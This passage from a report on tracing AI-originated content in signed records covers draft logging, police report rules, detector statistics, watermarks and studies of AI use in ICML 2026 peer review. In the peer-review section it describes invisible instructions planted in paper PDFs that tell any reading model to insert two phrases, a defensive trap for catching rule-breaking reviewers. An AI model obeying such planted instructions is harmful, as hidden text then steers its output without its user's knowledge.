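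The signatures prove that someone with the doctor's key approved this draft with these changes, and that the stored versions are the ones they signed. The auditor can then calculate the text share exactly. Kornai also stresses that the final signature means approval, not authorship, which would clarify something that most signed records don't specify.

The signatures don't prove that the doctor read the note, or that the stored draft was the only one. The doctor could have generated five drafts and stored the last. The model's name and the time are unverified claims unless the company that runs the model or an independent service confirms them. A hospital that controls the keys and the storage could also substitute a different draft and redo all the hashes and signatures. It could rule this out by sending each hash to an outside body at the time of signing, which would reveal practically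 nothing about the patient.

A more basic problem is that the log misses ideas that come from outside it. Suppose the doctor didn't notice the missing tablet, but asked a chatbot on a phone what else might cause the cough. When the chatbot mentioned blood-pressure tablets, the doctor remembered the patient's remark and typed it in. The stack would record the most important idea in the note as the doctor's, even though every signature would be valid.

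The stack could also have the opposite error, showing a diagnosis as the AI's when the doctor had said it aloud during the visit. It would help to store a hash of the transcript beneath the draft, and to keep the transcript itself for as long as privacy rules allow. An office that asks signers for a first answer could add that answer to the stack in the same way.

A list of changes also doesn't show whether a reworded AI sentence still expresses the AI's idea. Kornai suggests adding a note in such cases and concedes that the procedure can't replace good faith.

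### Police reports: what Draft One kept

Draft One, which the US company Axon sells to police forces, writes draft reports from body-camera audio. For its first years on the market, it saved neither the first draft nor any later version, according to a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, based on police records and Axon's manuals. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into their report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained.

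An Axon product manager told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Some police forces couldn't identify which of their reports had started as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months by searching for a line about Draft One that it required in each report.

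EFF gives an example of why the draft matters. A person may say "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening, and the report may present this as agreement or even a confession. With the draft, a defence lawyer could see whether the misinterpretation came from the software or the officer. Without it, the lawyer can use the recording to show that the report is wrong, but can't show where the error came from or whether the officer edited that passage.

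An Axon spokesperson replied that Draft One follows long-standing police practice, in which "only the final, approved report is saved and discoverable" (Ars Technica, *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). Axon wrote separately that the product's safeguards make its use visible at every stage.

Nobody expects officers to keep every sentence they type and delete, so the comparison has some force. But those sentences come from the witness who signs the report, whereas a Draft One draft comes from software that wasn't there. The draft is more like the findings that a winning lawyer proposes to a judge, which the New York court in *Gerenstein* had to do without. Being able to see that Draft One was used also doesn't help much with a dispute about one sentence. Axon (2025) describes a programme in which a language model analyses how officers edit their drafts,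 so comparing drafts with edited reports was technically possible.

### California's law and what it leaves out

California now requires police to keep the first draft. LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025) records that the bill became law on 10 October 2025. It is now California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which was in force in August 2026. For reports that AI wrote fully or in part, it has four main requirements:

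- The report must name each AI program and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail for the same period that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

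California's law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, so a prosecutor or defence lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said. According to EFF, Utah's law requires a disclaimer and requires officers to certify that they checked the report, but it doesn't cover the draft.

An earlier version of the California bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep every draft. The difference matters because officers can ask Draft One for a longer or shorter version, add details, or discard a draft and try again. If an officer edits the third version and the agency has kept only the first, anyone comparing that first draft with the final report will attribute some of the AI's changes to the officer. The law covers only software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types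 notes into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a report seems to fall outside it.

Axon has since added a setting, announced for December 2025, that saves the original draft before the officer inserts it into the report and starts editing (*Draft One User Guide*, 2026). It is off by default so that agencies can first update their retention rules. The software still doesn't save the intermediate edited versions. Agencies can also have it delete drafts together with the recordings they came from, but Axon warns them not to do so if they must keep reports longer than recordings.

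A less obvious gap is that Draft One doesn't store what officers tell it. Before it generates a draft, officers can type or dictate extra details, which it works into the text. The audit trail shows only whether an officer did this. If the stored draft mentions a smell of alcohol that nobody on the recording talks about, the draft won't show whether the officer supplied that detail or the AI invented it. To tell, an agency would have to keep the officer's notes too, just as Jo and Raghavan had to keep people's requests in order to count those people's own words as human.

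Agencies can also require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words before submitting it. This may make some officers read more closely, but it also makes the amount of editing poor evidence of review. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer in a hurry can reach the threshold by rearranging sentences.

### Privacy, surveillance and cost

Storing drafts costs very little. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so first drafts of Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would come to roughly 9 megabytes. Keystroke logs a hundred times that size would still fit on a cheap memory stick. Recordings are much larger, but police forces already store those. The greater expense is staff time for answering requests, redacting drafts and keeping old files and keys usable for decades. Kornai's scripts, for example, pay for two years of storage by default, after which someone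 has to renew it.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A stored draft preserves the errors that the signer removed, such as a spouse's organ transplant in a patient's note or a false accusation in a police report. Someone could leak the draft or mistake it for the final version. Hospitals and courts can reduce this risk by keeping drafts apart from the record and opening them only for audits and disputes. Recordings also put privacy at risk, but they are the best evidence of what a draft left out.

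Employers can also use detailed logs to monitor staff, since a record of every pause and absence from the window can easily become a measure of productivity. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people who wrote under recording, whose ratings of accountability, proof of authorship and their own unease averaged 3.73 out of 5, with higher scores more favourable. Some of them felt uneasy about how much detail was recorded. Another 30 people, who only inspected the certificates, rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36. Zhu and colleagues warn against using the certificates for general monitoring or as automatic proof of misconduct.

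Heavy monitoring could make the evidence worse. If officials expect trouble for a high AI share, they can consult a chatbot on their own phone and type in the result, which will look like careful human work in the log. For most records, the AI drafts, the signer's instructions and the signed version seem worth keeping, because they show how much of the text came from the AI and provide much of the evidence about where the ideas came from. Keystrokes mainly add the order and timing of changes, which is rarely enough to justify recording everything a doctor or judge types.

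## Inferring origin from the finished record

Most existing records have no saved draft or log, so anyone tracing where their content came from has to work from the finished text. A detector is a program that estimates from this text whether an AI produced it. Some recent detectors instead estimate how heavily an AI edited a text, whether its ideas came from an AI, or whether an AI chose a set of scores. How much a detector can show depends on how much human and AI records differ, and on whether it is used to judge one record or thousands.

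### A limit on every detector

Two rates describe a detector. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that it flags as AI, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, show that for any detector

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. To find it, take any set of possible texts and compare the probability that an AI's text is in the set with the probability that a person's text is. TV is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if people and the AI produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

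The proof starts from the set of texts that a detector flags. TPR is the probability that an AI text is in that set, and FPR is the probability that a human text is. The difference between them therefore can't be larger than the largest such difference over all sets of texts.

For example, suppose every clinical note is either plain, mixed or polished. Doctors write 70% plain notes, 20% mixed and 10% polished, and an AI writes 10% plain, 20% mixed and 70% polished. Polished notes give the largest difference, so the total variation (TV) is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A detector that flags only polished notes catches 70% of AI notes and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If it also flags mixed notes, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The gap between the two rates is 60 percentage points in both cases, and no other rule can make it larger.

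The best achievable detection rate can be far below the upper bound. If the clinic accepts no more than 1% false alarms, the bound is 61%, but the best the clinic can do is flag one in ten polished notes at random, which catches 7% of AI notes.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains the same limit through overlap, which is the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of each text's two probabilities. In the clinic, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, which equals 1 − TV. If human and AI texts are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of half the overlap, so it misclassifies 20% of the clinic's notes. No program can do better, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

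A detector can catch 90% of AI texts with 1% false alarms only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this will become harder to achieve as models get better at imitating people. In their estimates, the distance between human web text and the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, shrank as the model got larger. These estimates are crude because the researchers had to sort all words and word fragments into five groups to make the calculation possible.

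Detectors of fully AI-written documents have nevertheless become very good. Rajendhran and colleagues tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on benchmarks where each document was written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. It flagged 97.3% of the AI documents and 0.3% of the human ones. By the bound, the distance on those benchmarks must be around 0.97 or more, so overlap is not yet the main obstacle to detecting such documents.

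More text also helps. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) shows that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples from one source grows. In the clinic example, if ten notes all come from the same source, the best detector's average error falls from 20% to about 0.6%. This only works for a doctor who always or never uses AI, because otherwise the ten notes don't all come from one source.

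The bound also treats "human text" as one fixed thing, and Schnell argues that no such thing exists. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write differently. Schnell recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made them look more human. Several of the detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words.

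Those detectors are now out of date. Schnell also describes researchers who built detectors specifically for graduate admissions test essays and found near-perfect accuracy and no disadvantage for non-native speakers. A hospital or court should measure both error rates on its own kind of text before relying on a detector. Many clinical notes and rulings consist of standard phrases, so error rates from web articles may not apply to them.

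### What a flag is worth

Even if both rates are known, they don't tell us how likely it is that a flagged record had an AI draft. That also depends on how common such records are, which statisticians call the base rate. If *p* is the share of AI-drafted records,

chance that a flag is right = *p* × TPR ÷ (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-drafted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows what happens when an auditor runs it on 10,000 records.

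| | 20% are AI-drafted | 2% are AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted records flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Other records flagged | 80 | 98 |
| **Chance that a flag is right** | **96%** | **65%** |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when AI drafts are rare it produces far fewer correct flags and slightly more false ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If the false-positive rate is really 3%, perhaps because many of the signers write in a second language, only 38% of flags are correct at the lower base rate.

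The base rate for one record can differ from the average for the archive. If a note dates from 2015, before hospitals had AI scribes, the base rate is practically 0 and we can be sure that a flag is false. If the doctor had a scribe switched on in every visit that week, a flag adds almost nothing to what we already know. In a dispute, this background information can matter more than the detector's result.

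Many detectors display a percentage instead of a flag, and the percentage is easy to misread. As Schnell points out, "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that an AI wrote the text, the share of sentences that look like AI, or a raw score that the program has rescaled. Even if it is a probability, the developer had to assume a base rate to calculate it, and that base rate may be far from the rate in the archive.

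A flag on a single record is best used as a reason to look for other evidence, such as a saved draft or a scribe's usage log. Even a correct flag does not show whether the signer reviewed the text or made the decision alone.

### Estimating the share in a whole archive

False alarms are less of a problem for an archive, because an auditor can subtract them. The flagged records are the AI-drafted ones that the detector catches plus the others that it flags by mistake:

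flagged = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the right-hand column of the table, the detector flags 278 of 10,000 records, or 2.78%. The auditor can calculate the corrected share without knowing which flags were wrong: (2.78 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 2%, which matches the true share.

The correction depends on accurate values for both rates. If the true false-positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the same 278 flags would mean that only 0.9% of records were AI-drafted. This error matters much less when AI-drafted records are common. With 18.8% of records flagged, the estimate falls only from 20% to about 19%.

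The true-positive rate is a problem at any base rate, because developers often measure it on unedited AI text, while signers edit their drafts. Suppose 20% of records started as AI drafts, but editing cuts the detection rate from 90% to 45%. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 9.8% of all records. An auditor who still assumes a 90% detection rate would estimate that 9.9% of records started as AI drafts, about half the true share.

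Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the share without classifying any individual record. They developed the method for peer reviews at machine-learning conferences:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, which are almost certainly human.
2. Give a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions, and have it write reviews.
3. For each adjective, calculate the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it. These shares give a probability for any sentence under human authorship, *P*, and under AI authorship, *Q*.
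4. Treat the new reviews as a mixture, (1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*, where *α* is the share of AI sentences.
5. Choose the *α* under which the sentences that reviewers actually submitted are most probable.

A single adjective can illustrate the last step. If "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3% of AI sentences and 0.4% of the new sentences, the best estimate of *α* is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (3 − 0.1), or about 10%. This is the same correction as before, with the adjective as a very weak detector. An estimate from one adjective would be unreliable, so the method combines all adjectives except technical terms.

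Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, even for conferences that had not supplied the training reviews. The best competing detector, used to classify texts one by one and count the results, was off by up to 11.2 points. But the method also estimated between 1.6% and 2.4% for real reviews from before ChatGPT, where the true share was about zero, so it can't distinguish an archive with 1% AI text from one with none.

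The result is a share of sentences, so it is closer to the share of text that came from AI than to the number of records with AI drafts. An estimate of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten submitted a review written entirely by AI, or that every reviewer let an AI write a tenth of their review.

The method also reveals little about where the ideas came from. When the researchers had a model correct only typos and grammar, the estimate barely rose. When a model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full paragraphs, the method counted the result as AI text, as it would have if the model had invented the criticisms. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are consistent with reviewers using ChatGPT this way.

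An archive of rulings or clinical notes would need its own *P* and *Q*. The court or hospital could take old records for *P* and run a current model on the old case files for *Q*. It would have to redo *Q* for newer models, because each model overuses different words. And if people start to write "meticulous" themselves because they keep reading it, the method will count some human sentences as AI text.

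### Watermarks

The company that runs a model can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. This increases the distance between human and AI text, so the bound allows nearly perfect detection. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that uses word lists. Models produce tokens, which are words or parts of words, but it's simpler to think of whole words.

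1. Before the model chooses a word, the software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The division looks random, but anyone who knows the rule can repeat it.
2. The software raises the scores of all green words slightly. Where several words would do, the model now tends to pick a green one.
3. To test a text, someone who knows the rule counts the green words.

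A person who doesn't know the lists will use about half green words. The test measures how far the count is above that:

*z* = (green words − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

where *T* is the number of words. If 130 of 200 words are green, *z* is (130 − 100) ÷ √50, or about 4.2. Unmarked text reaches a *z* above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. In the researchers' own test, texts of 200 tokens had almost 160 green ones on average, and 98.4% of them passed this threshold.

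False alarms are so rare that the base rate hardly matters. Even if only 2% of records contained unedited watermarked text, more than 99% of the records with a *z* above 4 would contain it.

Editing weakens the mark. Suppose the signer replaces half of the 200 words by hand. Then 65 of the 100 remaining words should be green, and about 50 of the signer's 100 will be green by chance, for a total of 115. The expected *z* falls to 15 ÷ √50, or about 2.1. Roughly 170 of every 10,000 unmarked records would also reach that score, so it is weak evidence about any single record.

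This calculation assumes that the green list never changes. As *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes, that is true only of a later variant. In the original scheme, the list depends on the preceding words, so replacing a word also changes the list for the next one. If the signer replaces half the words at random, only a quarter of the words are both unchanged and preceded by their original neighbour, and the expected *z* is about 1.1. If the signer rewrites only the second half of the text, the expected *z* is still about 2.1.

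Length makes up for some of this, because *z* grows with the square root of the number of words. With a fixed list, an 800-word record with half its words replaced again has an expected *z* of 4.2. An auditor can also count green words across many records, which can show clear traces of AI drafts in an archive even if no single record does. A hundred of the 200-word records, each half rewritten, would together have an expected *z* of about 21.

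Predictable text is harder to watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", whether or not the watermark favors it. Records contain many such predictable passages, such as statutory wording and "no known drug allergies". Repeated phrases can also cause false alarms, because the detector scores the same pair of words the same way each time. The researchers suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, which seems essential for records that people write from templates.

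Watermarks need the AI company's cooperation, unlike the hidden phrases that ICML 2026 used to catch AI reviews. A missing watermark proves little, since the signer may have used a model that doesn't add one. A watermark is strong evidence that some of the wording came from a particular company's model, but a ruling would carry the same mark even if the judge had dictated the decision and the reasons to the model.

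### How much an AI edited, and where

A yes-or-no label is a poor fit for records that a person and an AI wrote together. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a detector to score the amount of AI editing in a text from 0 to 1. They used similarity measures to calculate how far AI-edited versions of human texts had moved from the originals, then trained the detector to predict that amount from the edited version alone.

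Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, divide EditLens scores into three zones: human below 0.16, AI-edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above that. They also found phrases that indicate editing, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently", which was about 21 times as common. But as their title indicates, AI editing doesn't leave the consistent stylistic traces that AI writing does.

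The EditLens score estimates how far a text is from its original, without access to that original. It doesn't measure what share of the text is AI-written, and the distance can be small even when the content has changed a lot. In Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, a model edited human peer reviews at four levels. Even after "extensive" editing, the embeddings of the new and old reviews had a similarity of 0.86. If an AI changes "viral cough" to "cough, possibly caused by new tablet" in a note, it changes the diagnosis while leaving nearly all the text the same.

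Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, estimate AI editing word by word. They define

editing magnitude = scope × intensity

Scope is the share of words that an AI edited, and intensity is how much it changed those words on average. For instance, an AI might lightly reword 240 words of a 300-word note, for a scope of 0.8 and an intensity of 0.25. Or it might write 60 of the 300 words from scratch, for a scope of 0.2 and an intensity of 1. The magnitude, which is scope times intensity, is 0.2 in both cases, but the second note has a new passage that somebody should check.

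To create training data, the researchers aligned each human text with its AI-edited version. A word that the AI kept counts as unedited. If the AI substituted a word, the intensity depends on how much the new word differs from the old one in meaning and context. An inserted word gets the maximum intensity of 1. Once trained, the program needs only the finished text.

MixDetect scores a randomly chosen edited word higher than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time. That's good enough to show which paragraphs an AI probably worked on, but not to determine whether the AI or the doctor added the word "likely" to a diagnosis. The intensity estimates for individual words are even less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.38 with the reference values.

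MixDetect and EditLens agreed on which of two versions of the same original was more heavily edited in at least 97.9% of comparisons. This agreement is limited evidence that either is accurate, because the researchers trained MixDetect on the EditLens data and the two could share the same errors.

Both programs were trained mainly on human texts that an AI had edited, whereas many signed records are AI drafts that a person has edited. Bao and colleagues report that the magnitude falls when people edit AI text, as it should. But the score doesn't show whether the person or the AI wrote the first draft. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) addresses this problem by sorting texts into four classes according to who created them and who edited them. Its detector uses logical structure to identify the creator and the style of short passages to identify the editor.

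Like the measures of idea share, neither program can point to a deletion, since a missing word has no place in the finished text.

These scores can guide a reviewer to passages in a single record that are worth checking against the source. The public *EditLens* demo works best with at least 50 words and carries a warning against using it to make consequential judgments about real people. The scores are more useful for an archive. A hospital could compare departments, or see whether the typical score rises after it buys a new AI scribe, but it would first need to test the scoring program on notes whose drafts it had kept.

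### Detecting ideas under the words

Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to detect where a document's ideas came from, whoever worded them. The difficulty is that nobody has a large collection of documents with reliable labels for the source of their ideas. The researchers got around this by hiding the wording from the detector:

1. A language model reduces a document to an outline. Each item has a role, such as "evidence" or "recommendation", and a short description of its content.
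2. For training, another model paraphrases the outline, so that almost none of the original phrasing survives.
3. IdeaLens learns to predict from the outline whether Pangram labelled the full document as human or AI.

The collection contains a million web documents. Pangram labels them by their wording, but IdeaLens isn't given the wording, so it has to find differences in content that correlate with the labels. This works if the ideas and wording of most web documents come from the same source. As a control, the researchers trained a second program, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels.

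IdeaLens was tested on documents that AI models wrote from human plans with increasing amounts of detail. When the prompt contained only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents as having AI ideas. When it contained a full outline of a human document, the rate fell to 6.8%. The largest drop came when the plans began to include content and not just structure. When the plans came from an AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of the documents at every level of detail, so it wasn't just reacting to longer prompts.

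The opposite test used the 50 stories that people wrote by hand from outlines of AI stories. The table compares the share of them that IdeaLens and Pangram 4 each flagged.

| Documents | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wording, full human outline | 6.8% | 92.4% |
| Human wording, AI outline | 68% | 8% |
| The original AI stories | 96% | 100% |
| Human web pages from before ChatGPT | 0.01% | 0% |

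ProseLens flagged none of the 50 handwritten stories, although it had learned from the same labels as IdeaLens. This is good evidence that the outlines account for the difference. With so few stories, however, the true rate for IdeaLens could be from 54% to 79%. The stories it missed generally had events or details that the writers had added, so some of those "errors" may fairly describe stories with ideas from both sources.

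The researchers also found that human ideas more often include details that matter to the author's point, cite sources that a reader can look up, and mention drawbacks, while AI ideas more often include details that would fit any similar subject and claims that go beyond the evidence. Someone relying on these differences could plausibly mistake a routine record written by a person for AI output. An official who refuses many incomplete applications each month may, without using AI, give reasons that would fit any of them.

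IdeaLens has other weaknesses that matter for records:

- It learned from English web documents of at least 500 words, such as articles, blogs and reviews. Many clinical notes are shorter.
- The outline can differ each time. In five repeated runs, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of ordinary documents but for only 52.5% of those near the threshold.
- It caught 51% to 79% of stories by four newer models, compared with 97% for older ones.
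- It sends each document to a commercial model to get the outline, which a hospital may not be allowed to do with patient notes.

The false-positive rate also depends on who worded the text. IdeaLens wrongly flags about 0.6% of fully human documents, but 5.3% of documents in which an AI reworded human ideas. In an archive where every record has AI wording and 20% have AI ideas, about 81% of flags would be correct at a detection rate of 91%. If only 2% had AI ideas, about a quarter of flags would be correct.

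An auditor could allow for this by sorting an archive with a wording detector and then correcting each part separately. Suppose IdeaLens flags 20% of the AI-worded records and 5% of the human-worded ones. With the rates above, the shares with AI ideas are (20 − 5.3) ÷ (91.1 − 5.3), or 17%, and (5 − 0.6) ÷ (68 − 0.6), or 6.5%. These rates come from web texts and stories, so an office would have to measure its own.

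Even then, the result is the share of records whose content as a whole looks like an AI's, not the share of ideas in any one record that came from an AI. IdeaLens would probably classify a decision as human if only the word "refuse" came from an AI draft.

### Detecting an AI's scores without any text

Some records contain almost no text to examine. A reviewer may submit scores with "N/A" in the comment box, and an annotator may give only numbers. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) try to detect AI judgments from the scores and the items scored.

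The detector combines the scores with measured properties of each item, including its length, readability and style. AI judges have known biases, such as a preference for long or complex answers. A judge who keeps giving higher scores to longer answers of similar quality may well be an AI, though a single score is little evidence either way.

A single score rarely shows such a pattern. On a dataset in which judges compare two answers on a seven-point scale, the detector's F1 was 0.64 for single judgments and 0.85 for groups of 16. For peer reviews with five scores each, F1 was 0.97 with all five scores and 0.72 with only one. Merging the seven-point scale into three points lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.58.

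Li and colleagues summarise these effects in a formula:

detectability = 1 − exp(−*β* × *m* × *d* × log *S* × TV²)

Here *m* is the number of judgments in the group, *d* is the number of scores per judgment, *S* is the number of points on the scale, and *β* is a constant that depends on the data and the model. TV is the distance between human and AI judgments. The formula treats the scores as independent, which is optimistic for five scores on the same paper, but it shows why groups are necessary. Log *S* is 0.69 for a yes-or-no decision and 1.95 for a seven-point score, so it takes almost three times as many yes-or-no decisions to provide the same information.

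The detection bound also applies to verdicts. Suppose an AI approves 70% of applications and officials on their own approve 62%. The total variation distance between their verdicts is then 0.08, so a detector that sees only the verdict and has a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 9% of AI verdicts, the sum of the two figures. Telling the two approval rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 380 decisions from the same source. Considering each application's content could reduce that number, as it does in the researchers' detector.

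The group must also come from one judge. In the experiments, either a person or an AI made all the judgments in a group. Detection got much harder when the judgments came from several models, with F1 falling from 0.998 to as low as 0.67 on one dataset. Models that people rated more highly in general were also harder to detect, so the method may become less effective as models improve. The researchers didn't test scores that a person had moved partway towards an AI's suggestion, which is what anchoring would produce.

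Scores can still add to what the text shows. When the researchers removed the text from 15% of peer reviews, a text detector alone reached 90.5%, and adding the score detector raised this to 99.3%.

The method can establish practically nothing about a single signed verdict, but it could reveal a pattern that deserves a closer look in hundreds of decisions by the same official or reviewer. To use it on an archive, an office would need examples of human and AI judgments on its own cases. It could get them much as Liang and colleagues did for peer reviews, by taking decisions from before AI drafts were available and having a current model decide the same cases.

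## How much AI-originated content has been found in real records

Researchers have looked for AI-originated content in peer reviews, clinical notes, court documents, parliamentary texts and government publications. Their headline figures range from under 2% to over 90%, mostly because the studies measure different things. Surveys measure the share of people, detectors measure the share of texts or passages, and studies of saved drafts measure the share of words.

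### Peer reviews under a ban on AI

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete evidence because it measures both how much reviewers used AI and whether it made a difference. It covers ICML 2026, a conference with 24,661 submitted papers, 17,886 reviewers and two policies on language models. The conservative policy banned them at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

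The researchers have three measures of how many reviewers used AI, and they disagree widely.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contained two hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 48% | 63% |

To catch reviewers who gave papers to a language model, the organisers put invisible instructions into each paper's PDF, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its answer. They drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000 and checked every match by hand. The chance of even one false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban was about 1 in 10,000. We can therefore be practically certain that about 800 of those reviews came from reviewers who had given the paper to a model. The organisers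 rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

But the trap misses most kinds of use. A reviewer who pastes in only their own notes for polishing never uploads the paper. Another may ask a model to explain the paper and then write the review alone, or notice the odd phrases and delete them. Under the permissive policy, the trap flagged 2.9% of reviews, although 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used a model. That is about three flags for every 100 users. At the same rate, the 1.5% of reviews flagged under the ban would correspond to about 47% of reviewers using a model. This estimate is very crude. People who break a rule may take more care to remove the traces, which would make 47% too low, or they may more often have a model write the whole review, which would make it too high.

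In an anonymous survey in July 2026, 165 of 732 reviewers who were barred from using a model (22.5%) admitted using one. The figure is probably too low, because it leaves out anyone who didn't admit it and the organisers didn't invite reviewers they had already caught. It does include people who used a model only to understand a paper, which leaves no trace in the wording. Only about 7% of all reviewers took part. Those with an award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%.

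Pangram, the commercial detector, classed 52.2% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, with a margin of error of about six points either way. It classed the other 48% as AI-generated or mixed. These may include reviews in which a person made every criticism and a model only smoothed the English. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled such polished reviews as AI-written. The ban also excused inadvertent use through grammar checkers, which might leave similar traces. Because the detector measures wording, the 48% can't be read as the rate of rule-breaking. Taking the three measures together, it seems likely that between a quarter and a half of the reviewers under the ban used a model in some way.

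Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for earlier conferences, written just after ChatGPT's release (cited in Kim and colleagues). Pangram's higher figure is the share of reviews with any AI wording rather than the share of text, so the difference isn't evidence of growth.

The survey also gives some idea of how much of the reviews' content came from AI. Of the reviewers who used a model, 73.8% had it edit or polish their text and 66.5% used it to understand the paper. Among those under the permissive policy, 40.7% had a model check whether the paper was technically correct, 24.2% brainstormed feedback or questions with it, and 14.8% used it to identify strengths or weaknesses. These uses can put an AI's ideas into a review even if the reviewer writes the text. But the percentages are shares of reviewers, so someone who took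 one question from a chatbot counts the same as someone who took every question from it.

Area chairs read a paper's reviews and recommend whether to accept it. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 47% had used an AI model in their work. Nearly half of those who described their use had a model combine the reviewers' opinions, so some recommendations are based on an AI's summary of reviews that were partly AI-written.

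### Whether the policy changed scores and decisions

The ICML 2026 organisers also ran two randomised comparisons. In one, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and put a random 10% under the ban. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

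Reviews written under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, so the area chairs may have just liked longer reviews.

The other comparison randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the average difference between the groups' scores was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

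These are effects of the policy, and the policy changed behaviour only partly. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews by the randomised reviewers under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. By this measure, the policy changed whether AI left its mark on about 13 of every 100 reviews. If the policy affected scores only through the use of AI, then

effect of AI use on a score = difference in average score ÷ difference in the share of reviews with AI use

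The confidence interval is then consistent with AI use raising or lowering a score by up to about half a point (0.07 ÷ 0.13) in the reviews where the policy determined whether AI was used. The survey suggests a much larger change in use, from 22.5% to 91.5%, though its respondents were not just the randomised reviewers. If use changed that much, the effect could be at most about 0.1 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affects average scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI use itself.

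An average near zero could also hide changes in individual judgments that cancel out, just as an office's approval rate can stay the same while individual decisions change. One reviewer said in the survey that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." The permissive policy forbade reviewers to delegate their judgment. Some did so anyway, but the comparison mostly concerns help with reading and wording, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a model decides the score.

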